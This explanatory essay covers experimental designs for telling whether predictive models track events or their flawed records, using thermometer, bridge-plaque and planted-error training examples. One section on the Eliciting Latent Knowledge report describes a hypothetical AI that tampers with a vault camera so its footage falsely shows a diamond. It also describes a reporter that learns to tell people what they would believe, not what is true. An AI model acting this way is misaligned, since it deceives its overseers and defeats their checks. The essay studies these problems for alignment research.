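# Experimental designs for telling whether a predictor tracks events or their records

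## Events, records and what a predictor is trained to predict

A predictive model is a program that uses the data it has to estimate data it has not seen. Language models, the most widely used kind, learn to continue text. Others learn to continue camera footage, instrument readings or official statistics. All of them train on reports about the world, and some of those reports are wrong. A model might predict reports well by estimating both what happened and how people and instruments record it, or by learning only the patterns in the reports. The difference matters to anyone who uses a model to find the true figure for a disease count or a river level.

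Suppose a weather station's thermometer reads 2 °C too high, so that on a day when the air reaches 20 °C, the station's log shows 22. The *event* is what happened or is the case, whether or not anyone wrote it down correctly. Here it is the air reaching 20 °C. The *record* is the text, reading or figure that reports the event and enters the training data, here the entry "22". The *recording channel* is the process that turns events into records, including its errors and omissions. At the station it includes the thermometer, the observer who copies the reading and the clerk who throws out illegible pages. A *divergence case* is a question that has one answer based on the event and another based on its record, such as "How warm was it that day?" An *independent check* is a source of truth about the event that does not pass through the same channel, such as an accurate thermometer in a neighbour's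 garden.

The station's fault is a *systematic error*. It follows a rule (add two degrees), so a model can learn to predict it. If a coin toss instead decided whether each reading was two degrees too high or too low, the error would be *random*, and the best forecast of the log on a 20 °C day would give 18 and 22 equal probability. Random errors of this sort average out over many readings, but a systematic error remains, and more data from the same station makes it easier to learn.

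### What the training score rewards

Developers first train a language model on a very large collection of text, a stage called pretraining. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts the model to raise the probability of the actual next token. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) gives the standard objective, which is to minimise the cross-entropy loss, the sum over every token in the corpus of −log p(token | preceding tokens). The only data in this formula are the tokens of the text, and it has no term for the air temperature.

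Suppose the corpus contains the station's log, with each entry treated as one token, and the log shows 22 when the true temperature was 20. A model that puts 99% on 22 has a loss of −ln 0.99, or about 0.01. A model that puts 99% on the true temperature and 1% on 22 has a loss of −ln 0.01, or about 4.6. More generally, if the log shows 22 in a share p of cases in a given context and 20 in the rest, a model that gives 22 the probability q and 20 the probability 1−q has an average loss of −p ln q − (1−p) ln(1−q), which is lowest at q = p. The best predictor of the log therefore matches the log's frequencies, including the errors caused by the faulty thermometer. *PretrainRL* (2026) also describes pretraining as fitting the distribution of the corpus, and traces much of the false information in models' answers to biases in that distribution, such as some facts appearing far more often than others.

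So a model that continues the log with 22 is correct, because its task was to supply the next entry, which is 22.

### Three candidate predictors

At least three kinds of predictor could produce a forecast for the station. A *record-only predictor* has learned regularities among records and has no separate estimate of the event. It computes the probability of the next entry directly from many earlier entries, and perhaps also from the season and the entries of nearby stations.

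An *event-and-channel predictor* estimates the event and, separately, how the channel will report it. In symbols, and assuming that the context bears on the entry only through the temperature:

P(record | context) = Σ P(record | event) × P(event | context),

where the sum runs over possible temperatures. If the model gives 99% to an air temperature of 20 °C, and its account of the channel adds two degrees, 22 receives 99% in the forecast of the log.

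The remaining candidate, an *event-only predictor*, estimates the air temperature and reports that. It outputs 20.

| Predictor | What it estimates | Forecast of the next entry | Loss when the entry is 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record-only | The log entry | 22 | 0.01 |
| Event-and-channel | The air temperature and the thermometer's error | 22 | 0.01 |
| Event-only | The air temperature | 20 | 4.6 |

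Training on the log pushes a model away from the event-only predictor at every entry. But the log fits the other two predictors equally well, which causes most of the difficulty. As long as the thermometer reads two degrees high and the model sees only this log, no amount of data can tell them apart.

Other text may favour the event-and-channel predictor. A farmer's diary and a shop's ice-cream sales both depend on the air temperature but not on the station's thermometer, and one estimate of that temperature helps to predict both. If the station replaces its thermometer, an event-and-channel predictor has to revise only its account of the channel, whereas a record-only predictor has to relearn the log. These are reasons to expect that a large and varied corpus favours some estimate of the event, but they do not establish that any given network has formed one. A valid test therefore needs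 cases where the two predictors give different answers.

### The camera in the two founding texts

The question in this form comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center. It describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system's predictor takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts the footage that will follow. The system then carries out actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some of those actions might tamper with the camera so that it still shows a diamond after a thief has taken the real one. Here the footage is the record and the diamond's location is the event. A perfectly accurate predictor would forecast footage of a diamond both when the diamond is safe and when it has been stolen and the camera tampered with in this way.

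Christiano and colleagues argue that a predictor which correctly forecasts footage after elaborate tampering must in some sense have inferred that the tampering took place. They use the term latent knowledge for information that is inside the predictor but does not show in its output. They assume that the predictor runs on a Bayes net, a network of variables in which each depends on some of the others with stated probabilities, so the tampering has to appear among the variables. They concede that real models will be messier and may use simple heuristics or correlations. The event-and-channel predictor is thus a premise of their analysis, chosen because a good solution should work at least in that case, and the report is not evidence that trained networks have this structure.

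An appendix makes the premise concrete with a two-step generative model. One function maps the earlier footage and the action to a list of hidden numbers, z, and another maps z to the later footage. Here z represents the event, and the second function represents the channel. But the loss does not require z to encode where the diamond is, because a compressed summary of the later footage would score equally well if it made that footage equally predictable. Only a further example, built on the cellular automaton Game of Life, cleanly separates events from records by stipulation. The events are full histories of live and dead cells, and the records are counts of cells in blocks of 1,000 by 1,000. The predictor discards every history that contradicts the counts so far and forecasts the next counts from the remaining histories.

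The report also describes a case similar to that of the penalised event-only predictor. Christiano and colleagues propose adding a second output to the predictor, a "reporter", and training it on people's answers to questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They want the reporter to be a direct translator, which reads the answer off the predictor's own estimate of the situation, but fear it might be a human simulator, which works out what a person watching the footage would answer. If the people who supply the training answers make any systematic error, the human simulator can copy it and get a lower loss than the direct translator. Christiano and colleagues regard bad data as the more tractable part of their problem, since developers could discard suspicious examples or count an answer as wrong only when a person is confident that it is. They also note that if 10,000 examples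 were enough to train the direct translator, training could tolerate an error rate well below one in 10,000. The weather station's error rate is far higher than that, because its fault affects every entry.

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) apply the idea of the camera to language models. Their camera is the whole data collection procedure, which leads from the world to text on the internet and then, through scraping and filtering, to the tokens in the corpus. For the weather station, the channel now includes the thermometer, the log, the website that publishes the log, the crawler that may not visit the website, and the filter that may drop pages of bare numbers. Anything that cannot pass through the camera cannot enter the training data, and they conclude that users cannot access it through the model.

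They hold that a good predictor has to model both the world and the camera, as the event-and-channel predictor does. Their main argument is that what people write depends heavily on their surroundings, so a model of the writer alone would predict text poorly. They do not expect a complete model of the world, though, because each added detail improves token prediction less. They expect higher fidelity close to the writer and lower fidelity further away. If that is right, a single model may track events in some cases and only their records in others. For example, the same network could contain a fair estimate of the air temperature during a famous heat wave, but only the log's usual patterns for an ordinary day at an obscure station.

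Hubinger and colleagues list alternatives to their picture, and the two closest to the record-only predictor are a loose collection of heuristics and a model of token transitions. They set both aside in the case of models that can generalise to other tasks at a human level or above, arguing that such performance requires more than heuristics or token statistics. No experiment in the paper tests this argument. A survey, *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), cites some evidence for their view from Othello-GPT, a network trained on sequences of moves in a board game, where researchers found signs of an internal representation of the game. However, a full list of moves determines the position on the board, so the record always matches the event in that setting. The survey also warns that ordinary pretraining does not guarantee reliable predictions under unfamiliar interventions,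 and changing the thermometer may well be such an intervention.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* makes two further points that matter for any experiment that uses prompts. First, a user can give a language model only more observations. Hubinger and colleagues call this an observation conditional. A user can condition on the camera showing a diamond, but not on the diamond being there. A prompt that reads "the true temperature was" is itself text, and a pure predictor will continue it as documents containing that phrase tend to continue. Even a date or web address attached to the text is only another observation, and may be false. The second point concerns which "camera", or data collection process, the model is predicting. The model may have a fixed account of one physical process, or it may represent many hypotheses about where its data come from and infer the most likely one from context.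 A sentence about a faulty thermometer could affect these two kinds of model quite differently.

### What a model outputs and what it represents

A model's output can differ from what it represents internally, though discussions of this subject often conflate the two. In the thermometer example, an event-and-channel predictor outputs 22 while holding an estimate of 20. A model that has seen corrected logs could instead learn to subtract two, and so output 20 when asked for the real temperature without holding any estimate of the weather. The output alone therefore does not show whether a model holds an estimate of the event.

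*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) makes a similar distinction for text, between whether someone would say a thing and whether it is true. A later proposal, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), builds this distinction into a model's design. It treats "Agent A asserts x" and "x is true" as separate variables, and the model must assign a probability to the second whenever it encounters the first. Ordinary pretraining does not require this. The proposed design includes a variable for the event, but whether the probabilities assigned to it would track the event is an empirical question.

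A model rewarded for correct answers may give true answers in training and still behave dishonestly elsewhere. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) separates truthfulness, where a statement matches the facts, from honesty, where it matches the speaker's own beliefs. Developers can reward true answers about things they can observe, but they cannot directly reward honesty because they have no direct access to the model's beliefs.

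A model's output also depends on its stage of development. A *base model* is a language model that has been pretrained on text but not yet trained to act as an assistant. The loss calculation above applies to it directly. A *post-trained model* is a base model that developers have trained further to follow instructions, reason or please raters. It may well answer 20 when asked for the temperature at the station and mention the fault, since raters tend to prefer that. Hubinger and colleagues leave open whether a model trained on human ratings is still a predictor under a narrower condition or has become something that pursues high ratings. Results from one stage therefore need to be tested separately at the other.

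*Log-odds* are often more convenient than probabilities for comparing outputs. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1−p)), so 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes about 2.2. On this scale, independent pieces of evidence add up. If a neighbour's reading is nine times as likely on a 20 °C day as on a 22 °C day, it adds about 2.2 to the log-odds that the day was 20 °C rather than 22 °C. Starting from even odds, one such reading gives a probability of 90%, and two independent ones give nearly 99%.

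Researchers study representation through a model's *internal activity*, the numbers that the network computes at each layer between input and output. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier trained to read a property, such as truth, from a weighted sum of those numbers. In a typical construction, *Social Priors* (2026) derives a truth direction from four labelled sets of 354 statements each, on cities and on Spanish–English translations, with the negations of both, and then measures where other claims fall along it. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) uses separate symbols for the distribution of truth labels in a dataset and the distribution in the model. This distinction matters because labels, like thermometer readings, are records. For the location of a well-known city, the record and the event almost always agree, so a probe trained on such statements could be following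 either one.

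## What a test must have before it can tell the two apart

Suppose a bridge opened in 1896, but its plaque says 1894 and every guidebook copies the plaque. A language model's answer to "When did the bridge open?" then seems to show whether it follows events or records. A model is an *event-tracker* if its answers to such questions mostly match the event, and a *record-tracker* if they mostly match the record. A test can tell the two apart only if it uses cases where the record differs from the event, checks what happened independently of the record, uses a model that could have worked out the truth from its data, and includes a control showing that the model understood the question.

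These labels describe only a predictor's answers. A record-only predictor will normally be a record-tracker, but an event-and-channel predictor may be one too if the prompt looks like the start of a guidebook entry. So if a test meets all the requirements, repeated answers like 1896 are fairly good evidence that the model estimates events, while repeated answers like 1894 are weaker evidence that it doesn't.

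### The four requirements

The need for *divergence cases* follows from Bayes' rule:

odds after the answers = odds before × P(answers | event-tracker) / P(answers | record-tracker).

If a bridge's plaque is correct, both kinds of model give the year on the plaque. The ratio is then close to 1, so the answer barely changes the odds.

Divergence cases are often so rare that they barely affect an average score. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for wrong labels in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They found 1,428 of its 50,000 validation images, about 3%, for which human reviewers agreed on a different label. Correcting these labels barely changed the overall ranking of 34 image classifiers. But on the mislabelled images alone, the large network NASNet ranked 1st against the original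 labels and 29th against the corrected ones, while the much smaller ResNet-18 went from last to first. NASNet had learned the labellers' mistakes better than ResNet-18 had. This does not show that NASNet is a record-only predictor, because an event-and-channel predictor would also have copied the mistakes.

The test also needs an *independent check* on the year 1896, such as the builder's accounts. A tester who looks the year up in another guidebook will mark 1894 correct and the event-tracker's answer, 1896, wrong.

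Partial dependence is harder to notice. Northcutt and colleagues used the predictions of one network, a ResNet-50, to pick out suspicious ImageNet labels, then showed each image to five crowd workers. An image entered the set of 1,428 only if most workers preferred the algorithm's suggested label. This selection probably favoured networks similar to ResNet-50, which itself rose from 20th place to 2nd. Experts also found label errors in 16% of a sample of images that the algorithm had not flagged, so the set is not a fair sample of ImageNet's mistakes either.

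A second language model is a poor check on the first because models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, against the one third expected from random choice. More accurate models shared more of their errors. A model that grades others tends to overrate those less accurate than itself, because it marks their shared mistakes as correct. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

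Models can agree even without a shared record. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) gave models random strings and told them to choose A, B, C or D. There was no right answer and nothing to remember, but the choices of some pairs of models still correlated at up to 0.35.

The test must also use a case where the model could have worked out the truth from its training data. If the corpus holds only copies of the plaque, 1894 is the best answer available, so a model could give it out of ignorance rather than a tendency to follow records. The corpus must also contain evidence that doesn't come from the plaque, such as newspaper reports from 1895 of people queuing for the ferry because the river had no bridge. If the developers keep the corpus secret, a tester can at least ask about the ferry separately to see whether the model has that information.

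Denisov-Blanch and colleagues asked five models 100 yes-or-no questions about events that took place after the models' training data ended. Every method they tried for combining the answers scored about as well as a coin toss. These low scores reflect missing information, so they don't show whether the models follow records.

Finally, the test needs a *control for understanding*. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, gave language models 11 kinds of task with one rule changed, such as addition in base 9 instead of base 10. The models did worse under the changed rules, but they might have ignored the instruction, so the researchers added a much easier question whose answer also depends on the rule, such as which number follows a given one. In base 9, the number after 8 is 10. A model that passes this check and still fails the addition has understood the rule but cannot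 apply it well.

*TruthfulQA* (2021), a set of questions that invite popular false answers, controls for confusing wording by editing the questions into ordinary trivia with the same form. If the form had caused the errors, models should have failed many of the edited questions too, but the results suggested that form was not the main cause. For the bridge, a tester can ask the same question about similar bridges with correct plaques, and can also ask what year the plaque gives. A model that answers 1896 to the original question and 1894 to the question about the plaque has at least distinguished the event from its record.

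Understanding an instruction can also produce a false positive. Suppose the prompt warns that the plaque is wrong and offers a choice between 1894 and 1896. A model can pick 1896 just because the warning rules out 1894, without estimating when the event happened. *Counterfactual reasoning* (2023) deals with a similar problem. After a sentence that imagines cats as vegetarians, for example, a model may favour the word "cabbages" only because "vegetarians" appears nearby. The experimenters therefore kept the imagined context but began the next sentence with "In reality". A model that uses more than cue words should then sharply reduce its preference for "cabbages".

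The equivalent for the bridge is to give the same warning about a plaque that is correct. With two options per question, four kinds of model then give different patterns of answers:

| Model | False plaque, with warning | Correct plaque, with warning | Correct plaque, no warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event-tracker | True year | True year | True year |
| Record-tracker | False year | True year | True year |
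| Obedient to the prompt | True year | False year | True year |
| Guesser | Either | Either | Either |

The middle column is a fair test only if the model has strong evidence about the bridge. If the evidence is weak, the warning could reasonably lead an event-tracker to give the wrong year.

### What 20 questions can show

Imagine a test of 1,000 questions, each with two possible answers, in which the record is wrong on 2%. Only 20 questions then carry information about which kind of model is answering. Suppose an event-tracker would be right on 80% of those 20 and a record-tracker on 10%, and the model gets 14 right and 6 wrong. If the answers are independent of one another, the ratio in Bayes' rule is

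(0.8/0.1)¹⁴ × (0.2/0.9)⁶ ≈ 5 × 10⁸.

The answers favour the event-tracker by about 500 million to 1. In log-odds, each correct answer adds 2.08 and each wrong one subtracts 1.50, for a total of about 20.

Nearly all of this would be invisible in the overall score. If both kinds of model are right on 95% of the other 980 questions, the event-tracker's expected score is 94.7% and the record-tracker's is 93.3%. The standard error of a score near 94% on 1,000 questions is about 0.75 percentage points, so the 1.4-point difference is less than two standard errors.

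But 500 million to 1 compares only two hypotheses, and the model may be doing something else. Suppose it guesses, and so has a 50% chance of being right on each question. The ratio of event-tracker to guesser is

(0.8/0.5)¹⁴ × (0.2/0.5)⁶ ≈ 3.

If all three hypotheses start out equally likely, the event-tracker ends with a probability of about 75% and the guesser with about 25%. The record-tracker is practically excluded, but the model's answers may still carry no information about when the bridges opened. With four options per question, a guesser would be right only 25% of the time, and the ratio of event-tracker to guesser would rise to about 4,200. That gain disappears if the model can rule out two options as absurd and guesses between the other two.

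The 980 ordinary questions can expose a model that guesses everywhere, since it would get only about half of them right. But they would miss a model that knows famous bridges and guesses about obscure ones, so the test also needs ordinary questions about bridges as obscure as those in the divergence cases.

Another hypothesis fits the result even better. If, for each of the 20 bridges, 70% of the guidebooks give the true year and 30% the false one, a model that reproduces these proportions would be right on 14 of the 20 on average. The 14 correct answers favour this model over the event-tracker by nearly 2 to 1. Such a model only needs to have learned how often each year appears in the guidebooks.

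The calculation also treats the 20 answers as independent evidence. If the false years all come from a few unreliable guidebooks, the model's answers may be right or wrong together. If they were linked in groups of five, the log-odds would shrink to roughly a fifth, or about 4. The odds against the record-tracker would then be about 55 to 1, and the result would hardly distinguish an event-tracker from a guesser.

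### Why beating the records is not enough

If the records are right 55% of the time and the model is right 80% of the time, the model does not necessarily have its own estimate of events. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) shows why. The paper uses the word transcendence for a model that outperforms every expert who produced its training data, where an "expert" is anyone who supplies answers, however bad.

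They start with k experts, each equally likely to have answered any given question. If expert i gives answer y to question x with probability fᵢ(y | x), a model that fits the data perfectly learns the average:

f(y | x) = (1/k) Σ fᵢ(y | x).

In this setting, a model that draws its answers from the probabilities it has learned has an expected score equal to the average of the experts' scores, which cannot exceed the best expert's score.

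A change in how the software draws answers can alter the result. Text generators commonly raise each probability to the power 1/T and then rescale the results so that they add up to 1. The number T is called the *temperature*. At T = 1 the probabilities stay the same, and at lower temperatures the likelier answers gain at the expense of the others. Near zero, the model always gives the commonest answer, which amounts to a vote among the experts. (Zhang and colleagues print a slightly different formula with the same limit.)

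If 60% of the records for a four-option question are random picks and the other 40% are correct, a quarter of the random picks will also be correct. The correct answer's share is then 0.40 + 0.15 = 0.55, and each wrong answer's share is 0.15. At T = 0.5 the software squares these shares and rescales them to sum to 1, which raises the correct answer's share to 0.55² / (0.55² + 3 × 0.15²) ≈ 0.82. If the 60% all contain the same mistake instead, that mistake's share rises from 0.60 to 0.60² / (0.60² + 0.40²) ≈ 0.69 at the same temperature.

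| Share of the correct answer | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of records random | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| 60% of records share one mistake | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.16 |

A low temperature removes random errors but amplifies systematic ones, and it can select a shared mistake even when most records don't contain it. Suppose 60% of the records are random, 21% share a mistake and 19% are correct. If the random records add 15 percentage points to both the mistake and the truth, the totals are 36% and 34%, and a low temperature selects the mistake.

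Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on chess in 2024. They took about a billion human games from the website Lichess and trained networks with 50 million parameters (adjustable numbers) to predict the next character in the written list of moves. They trained each network only on games by players rated below a set limit of 1000, 1300 or 1500, and never gave it a board or a statement of the rules. They then rated each network over 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, at three levels of difficulty.

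At a temperature of 0.001, the networks with limits of 1000 and 1300 reached ratings of about 1500, although another passage in the paper puts the first nearer 1450. The network with a limit of 1500 did not surpass its sources. The researchers suggest that better players' moves vary less, leaving fewer independent errors to cancel out, and they found less variety in the games with higher limits. The lower temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of only about two percentage points per move, but by much more in a few positions, which is consistent with a vote that removes occasional blunders. Zhang and colleagues describe the effect as the removal of errors and do not claim evidence of new abstract reasoning.

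A vote among the moves recorded for each exact position cannot be the whole explanation, because most positions after about move 16 occur only once in the data. The network must pool moves from similar positions, which suggests it has some internal representation of the board. But in chess, as with Othello-GPT, the record of the position always matches the event.

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), Abreu, Zhang and colleagues tested the same mechanism on facts. They invented a network of fictional people and places and simulated experts who each knew only some of the facts and had random false beliefs about the rest. Then they trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on short texts by these experts. With 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts, the model answered over 80% of questions correctly when it always gave its most likely answer. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy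 stayed close to 20%.

They also describe a way to beat the experts when non-experts share misconceptions, which works if people write more about what they know. Suppose a lawyer is right on 90% of legal questions and 20% of cooking questions, and a cook is the reverse, so each averages 55%. If each writes 80% of the text on their own subject, a model that reproduces the mixture is right 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 76% of the time, even at a temperature of 1. The earlier impossibility result doesn't apply here because the experts are no longer equally likely to answer every question. The model still doesn't need to estimate the event, because the truth is the more common record on each subject.

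In practice, language models often seem closer to the shared-mistake case. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues took 25 answers per question from each of five open models and combined them in several ways, including majority vote. No method consistently improved on single answers. On a set of mathematics problems, the most common wrong answer made up 65–87% of all wrong answers when the vote was wrong. In the Colombian law test, a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) is more favourable to voting across models, but in its theory, too, a vote becomes more accurate as the models' errors become less correlated.

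Some voting rules can in principle produce the right answer even when most respondents share a mistake. Under the Surprisingly Popular rule, each respondent gives an answer and predicts how others will vote, and the winner is the answer that gets more votes than predicted. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues use the example of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Suppose 80% of people wrongly say yes and predict 95% agreement, while the 20% who know the capital is Harrisburg predict that 80% will say yes. The average prediction for "no" is 8% and its actual share is 20%, so "no" correctly wins. The rule works because the informed minority estimates both the truth and other people's error, much as an event-and-channel predictor would.

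The rule did not work reliably for the five models. The result on 35 expert-level questions deserves little weight because the main text and appendix conflict. The main text reports that the opposite of the rule's choice was right 80% of the time, while the appendix reports large gains from the rule itself. The models predicted one another's answers far better than they judged their own correctness. This may show less insight into others than it seems, because a model that expects others to agree with it will predict well when they share its errors.

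A convincing divergence case therefore needs a false answer that is more common in the training data than the true one, including in texts on that subject. The truth must still follow from other texts, as the bridge's date follows from the reports about the ferry. Abreu and colleagues tested part of this ability with questions that required two facts from different experts, neither of whom could have answered alone. A larger model, with a billion parameters, got 34% right when it answered directly and over 60% when it wrote out the intermediate step. A shortcut based on which names and relations occur together got 20%. But the experts in that experiment wrote no false statements, so it didn't test whether the model would still give the inferred answer when a false one was more common.

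## Training small models on corpora with planted errors

A tester who gets a wrong answer from a large language model rarely knows how often the error appeared in its training data, or whether the same data held enough evidence to correct it. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing the events, writing a corpus with errors of a known kind planted at a known rate, and training a new model on it. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) used more than 500 training runs to compare random errors with errors that follow one false rule. The models learned the false rule about as readily as the truth. The study also shows that such a test can easily suggest a preference for truth that the model doesn't have.

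### Random slips and a single false rule

The main corpus has 5,000 mathematics problems covering multi-step arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each problem appears once with a correct step-by-step solution and once with a wrong one. For example, one problem is to simplify 3 × (2x + 5) − 4x. The correct solution expands the bracket to 6x + 15 and ends with 2x + 15. In the random version of the corpus, one step of each wrong solution contains a plausible slip, so this one might end with 2x + 11. In the other version, all wrong solutions to problems of the same type contain the same mistake. If the mistake is multiplying only the first term in the bracket, 3 × (2x + 5) becomes 6x + 5 and the answer is 2x + 5.

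The correct answer corresponds to the event, and the written solution to its record. SymPy, a computer algebra program, independently verifies the answers. The random slips are like occasional misreadings of a good thermometer. The false rule is like a thermometer that reads two degrees too high, except that the rule affects only half of the records.

Krestnikov trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, with 3.5 million to 86 million parameters. Later runs went up to 3.08 billion. Every network started from random weights, so none had prior training in mathematics. A second corpus gives only one solution to each problem, which is correct half the time. This is closer to most archives, which hold a single entry for each event.

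The hypothesis behind the experiment treats training as compression. The higher the probability a model assigns to a text, the shorter the code needed to store it, so minimising the cross-entropy loss is equivalent to minimising the length of that code. A correct rule is short and covers thousands of problems, whereas random errors have to be stored one at a time. A single false rule, however, can be as short as the correct one. Krestnikov therefore expected the models to favour correct answers over random errors, but not over a false rule.

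### How a model can seem to prefer the truth

One way to measure this is to show the model a correct and a wrong solution to the same problem and count how often it gives the correct one a higher probability. This rate is the *pair accuracy*. In an early set of runs with random errors, pair accuracy was 65% for the smallest models and 85% for those with 86 million parameters. When the errors followed a single false rule, pair accuracy stayed between about 43% and 51%.

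But a model that only copies frequencies can also have high pair accuracy. Suppose half of the solutions to a kind of problem are correct, and the other half is split evenly among four different wrong answers. A model that reproduces these proportions gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and each wrong answer 0.125. Its pair accuracy is 100%, because the correct answer is more probable than any wrong one. With only one wrong answer, both would have a probability of 0.5 and neither would rank higher. Low-temperature sampling removes random errors for the same reason, since each wrong answer is less probable than the correct one.

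The trap still applies in the main corpus, even though each problem there has just one wrong solution. A model that has not memorised which error goes with which problem will spread its probability over all the errors that could have occurred.

The current version of the paper replaces pair accuracy with the correct solution's share of the probability:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σ P(wrongⱼ)).

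The sum runs over every wrong solution the error-writing program could have produced for that problem. In the example, the share is 0.5 / (0.5 + 4 × 0.125) = 0.5. If correct and wrong solutions are equally common, a model that copies frequencies has a share of 50%, however many different wrong answers there are. This is the null value, the expected result if the model favours neither correct nor wrong solutions. With K wrong solutions for each correct one, the null value is 1/(K + 1).

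The two measures can give very different results. On random errors, the models with 3.5 million parameters had a pair accuracy of about 72% on the listed answers, but gave the correct answer a share of only 18.6%.

The new measure also overturned one of the most striking claims in the first version. Krestnikov had trained the smallest models on several false rules for each type of problem, choosing one at random each time. Pair accuracy jumped when Krestnikov added a second false rule, which suggested that a model might accept one consistent falsehood but filter out several that conflict.

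| False rules per type of problem | Pair accuracy | Share of the correct solution (null 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.6% | 47.9% |
| 2 | 77.6% | 47.8% |
| 3 | 82.8% | 41.8% |
| 5 | 84.8% | 41.9% |
| 10 | 88.3% | 38.7% |

The share did not change when the second rule was added, and it fell as more were added. Under the compression account, the model needs extra code to specify which false rule applies to each problem, one bit for two rules and about 3.3 bits for ten. This extra code should shift probability to the correct answer, a claim Krestnikov later withdrew. The loss is lowest when the false solutions together receive half of the probability, matching their frequency, and splitting that half among more rules does not change the total.

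He also abandoned the broader idea that a model favours the truth more strongly as the errors become harder to compress. The initial evidence included a correlation of 0.67 between pair accuracy and the difference in how much ordinary file compression shrank correct and wrong solutions. But four of the nine data points came from the runs with several false rules, where pair accuracy is misleading. On the five points for one to ten rules, the compression difference has a correlation of −0.90 with the share, though with so few points this could be chance.

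### What the corrected measure shows

When the planted errors were random, the largest models in the main set gave the correct answer more often than it appeared in the training data, but they did not when the errors all followed one false rule.

| Parameters | Random errors, both solutions shown | Random errors, one solution per problem | Single false rule, one solution per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
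| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 50.2% | 47.3% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 57.6% | 49.2% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 59.0% | 50.0% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 59.4% | 50.1% |

For a single false rule in the main corpus, the share was between 46.7% and 49.3% on problems whose correct and false solutions had the same length. Matching the lengths matters because the false solutions were slightly shorter on average, and shorter texts tend to have higher probability.

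A small model may give the correct answer little probability because it cannot do the mathematics, so the low figures at the top of the table do not show a preference for errors. To estimate this effect, Krestnikov trained models on a related set of problems without false solutions, where the share should be 100%. It was 99.7% at 86 million parameters but only 64.1% at 3.5 million. A share well above 50% is therefore easier to interpret than one below 50%.

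When half of the solutions in a corpus are correct, the loss is lowest at a share of exactly 50%. A share of 59% on every problem would raise the loss by only about 0.016 per solution. Training therefore does little to correct such an imbalance, but it does not encourage it either.

The share also leaves out wrong answers that are not on the list. A model that gave 50% to the correct answer, 35% to the listed errors and 15% to other wrong answers would have a share of 59% because it had learned the errors imprecisely, not because it favoured correct answers. The share alone cannot distinguish between these two causes.

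Runs with more errors make the blurring explanation harder to sustain, though they do not exclude it. Krestnikov gave models with 86 million parameters one, two or four random errors for each correct solution:

| Wrong solutions per correct one | Null value | Share of the correct solution | Excess over the null, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 56.3% | 6.3 |
| 2 | 33.3% | 44.9% | 11.6 |
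| 4 | 20.0% | 36.1% | 16.1 |

The excess grew as errors became more common. Among solutions of equal length it rose more slowly, from 7.3 to 7.6 and then 11.4 points. Blurring alone could explain the 36.1% share only if about 45% of the model's probability fell on unlisted wrong answers. Each figure comes from only two training runs. Pair accuracy, the older measure, fell from 88.7% to 76.3% over the same range of error rates, so it would have made the effect appear to weaken.

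The models also wrote out their own solutions, with the software always choosing the most likely next character. At every size, they solved more problems after training on random errors than after training on a false rule. The models with 86 million parameters solved 52.8% of 500 problems after training on random errors and 35.6% after training on a false rule. At 3.5 million parameters, the figures were 30.5% and 20.8%. A user who asks for one answer can therefore benefit from the randomness of the errors even if the model has no preference for truth. But the benefit depends on the task. At 86 million parameters, the models trained on random errors solved 79.5% of the differentiation problems but none of the multi-step arithmetic problems.

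### A consistent fault in the recording channel

The most important result for recording errors is the share of about 50% against a single false rule. Half of the solutions in that corpus are correct, and the correct rules agree with one another across thousands of problems, but this gave them no advantage because the false rule was just as regular. A station whose thermometer always reads two degrees high is an even harder case, since its log contains no correct entries.

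When correct solutions were the minority in the corpus, the smallest models usually gave the incorrect solution the higher probability. The correct solution had the higher probability in 27.8% of pairs when 40% of the corpus was correct, and in 9.6% when 20% was correct. Mass-splitting does not affect these figures, because each problem has only one false answer.

The false rules do not need to agree with one another. In one condition, addition always came out one too high and subtraction two too low, so the rules were arithmetically inconsistent. The smallest models still gave the correct solution the higher probability in only 49% of pairs. The result seems to depend mainly on whether the model can predict the error from the problem, which is also the definition of a systematic error used here.

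In a more direct test of this idea, Krestnikov made each false answer to a multiplication problem the correct product plus one of ten fixed offsets. One digit computed from the problem determined the offset, so a model could learn the error rule and apply it to new problems. The correct answer's share fell to 43–45% in the larger models. When the offset depended on two or three digits, the models learned the rule less well and the share rose back to about 50%.

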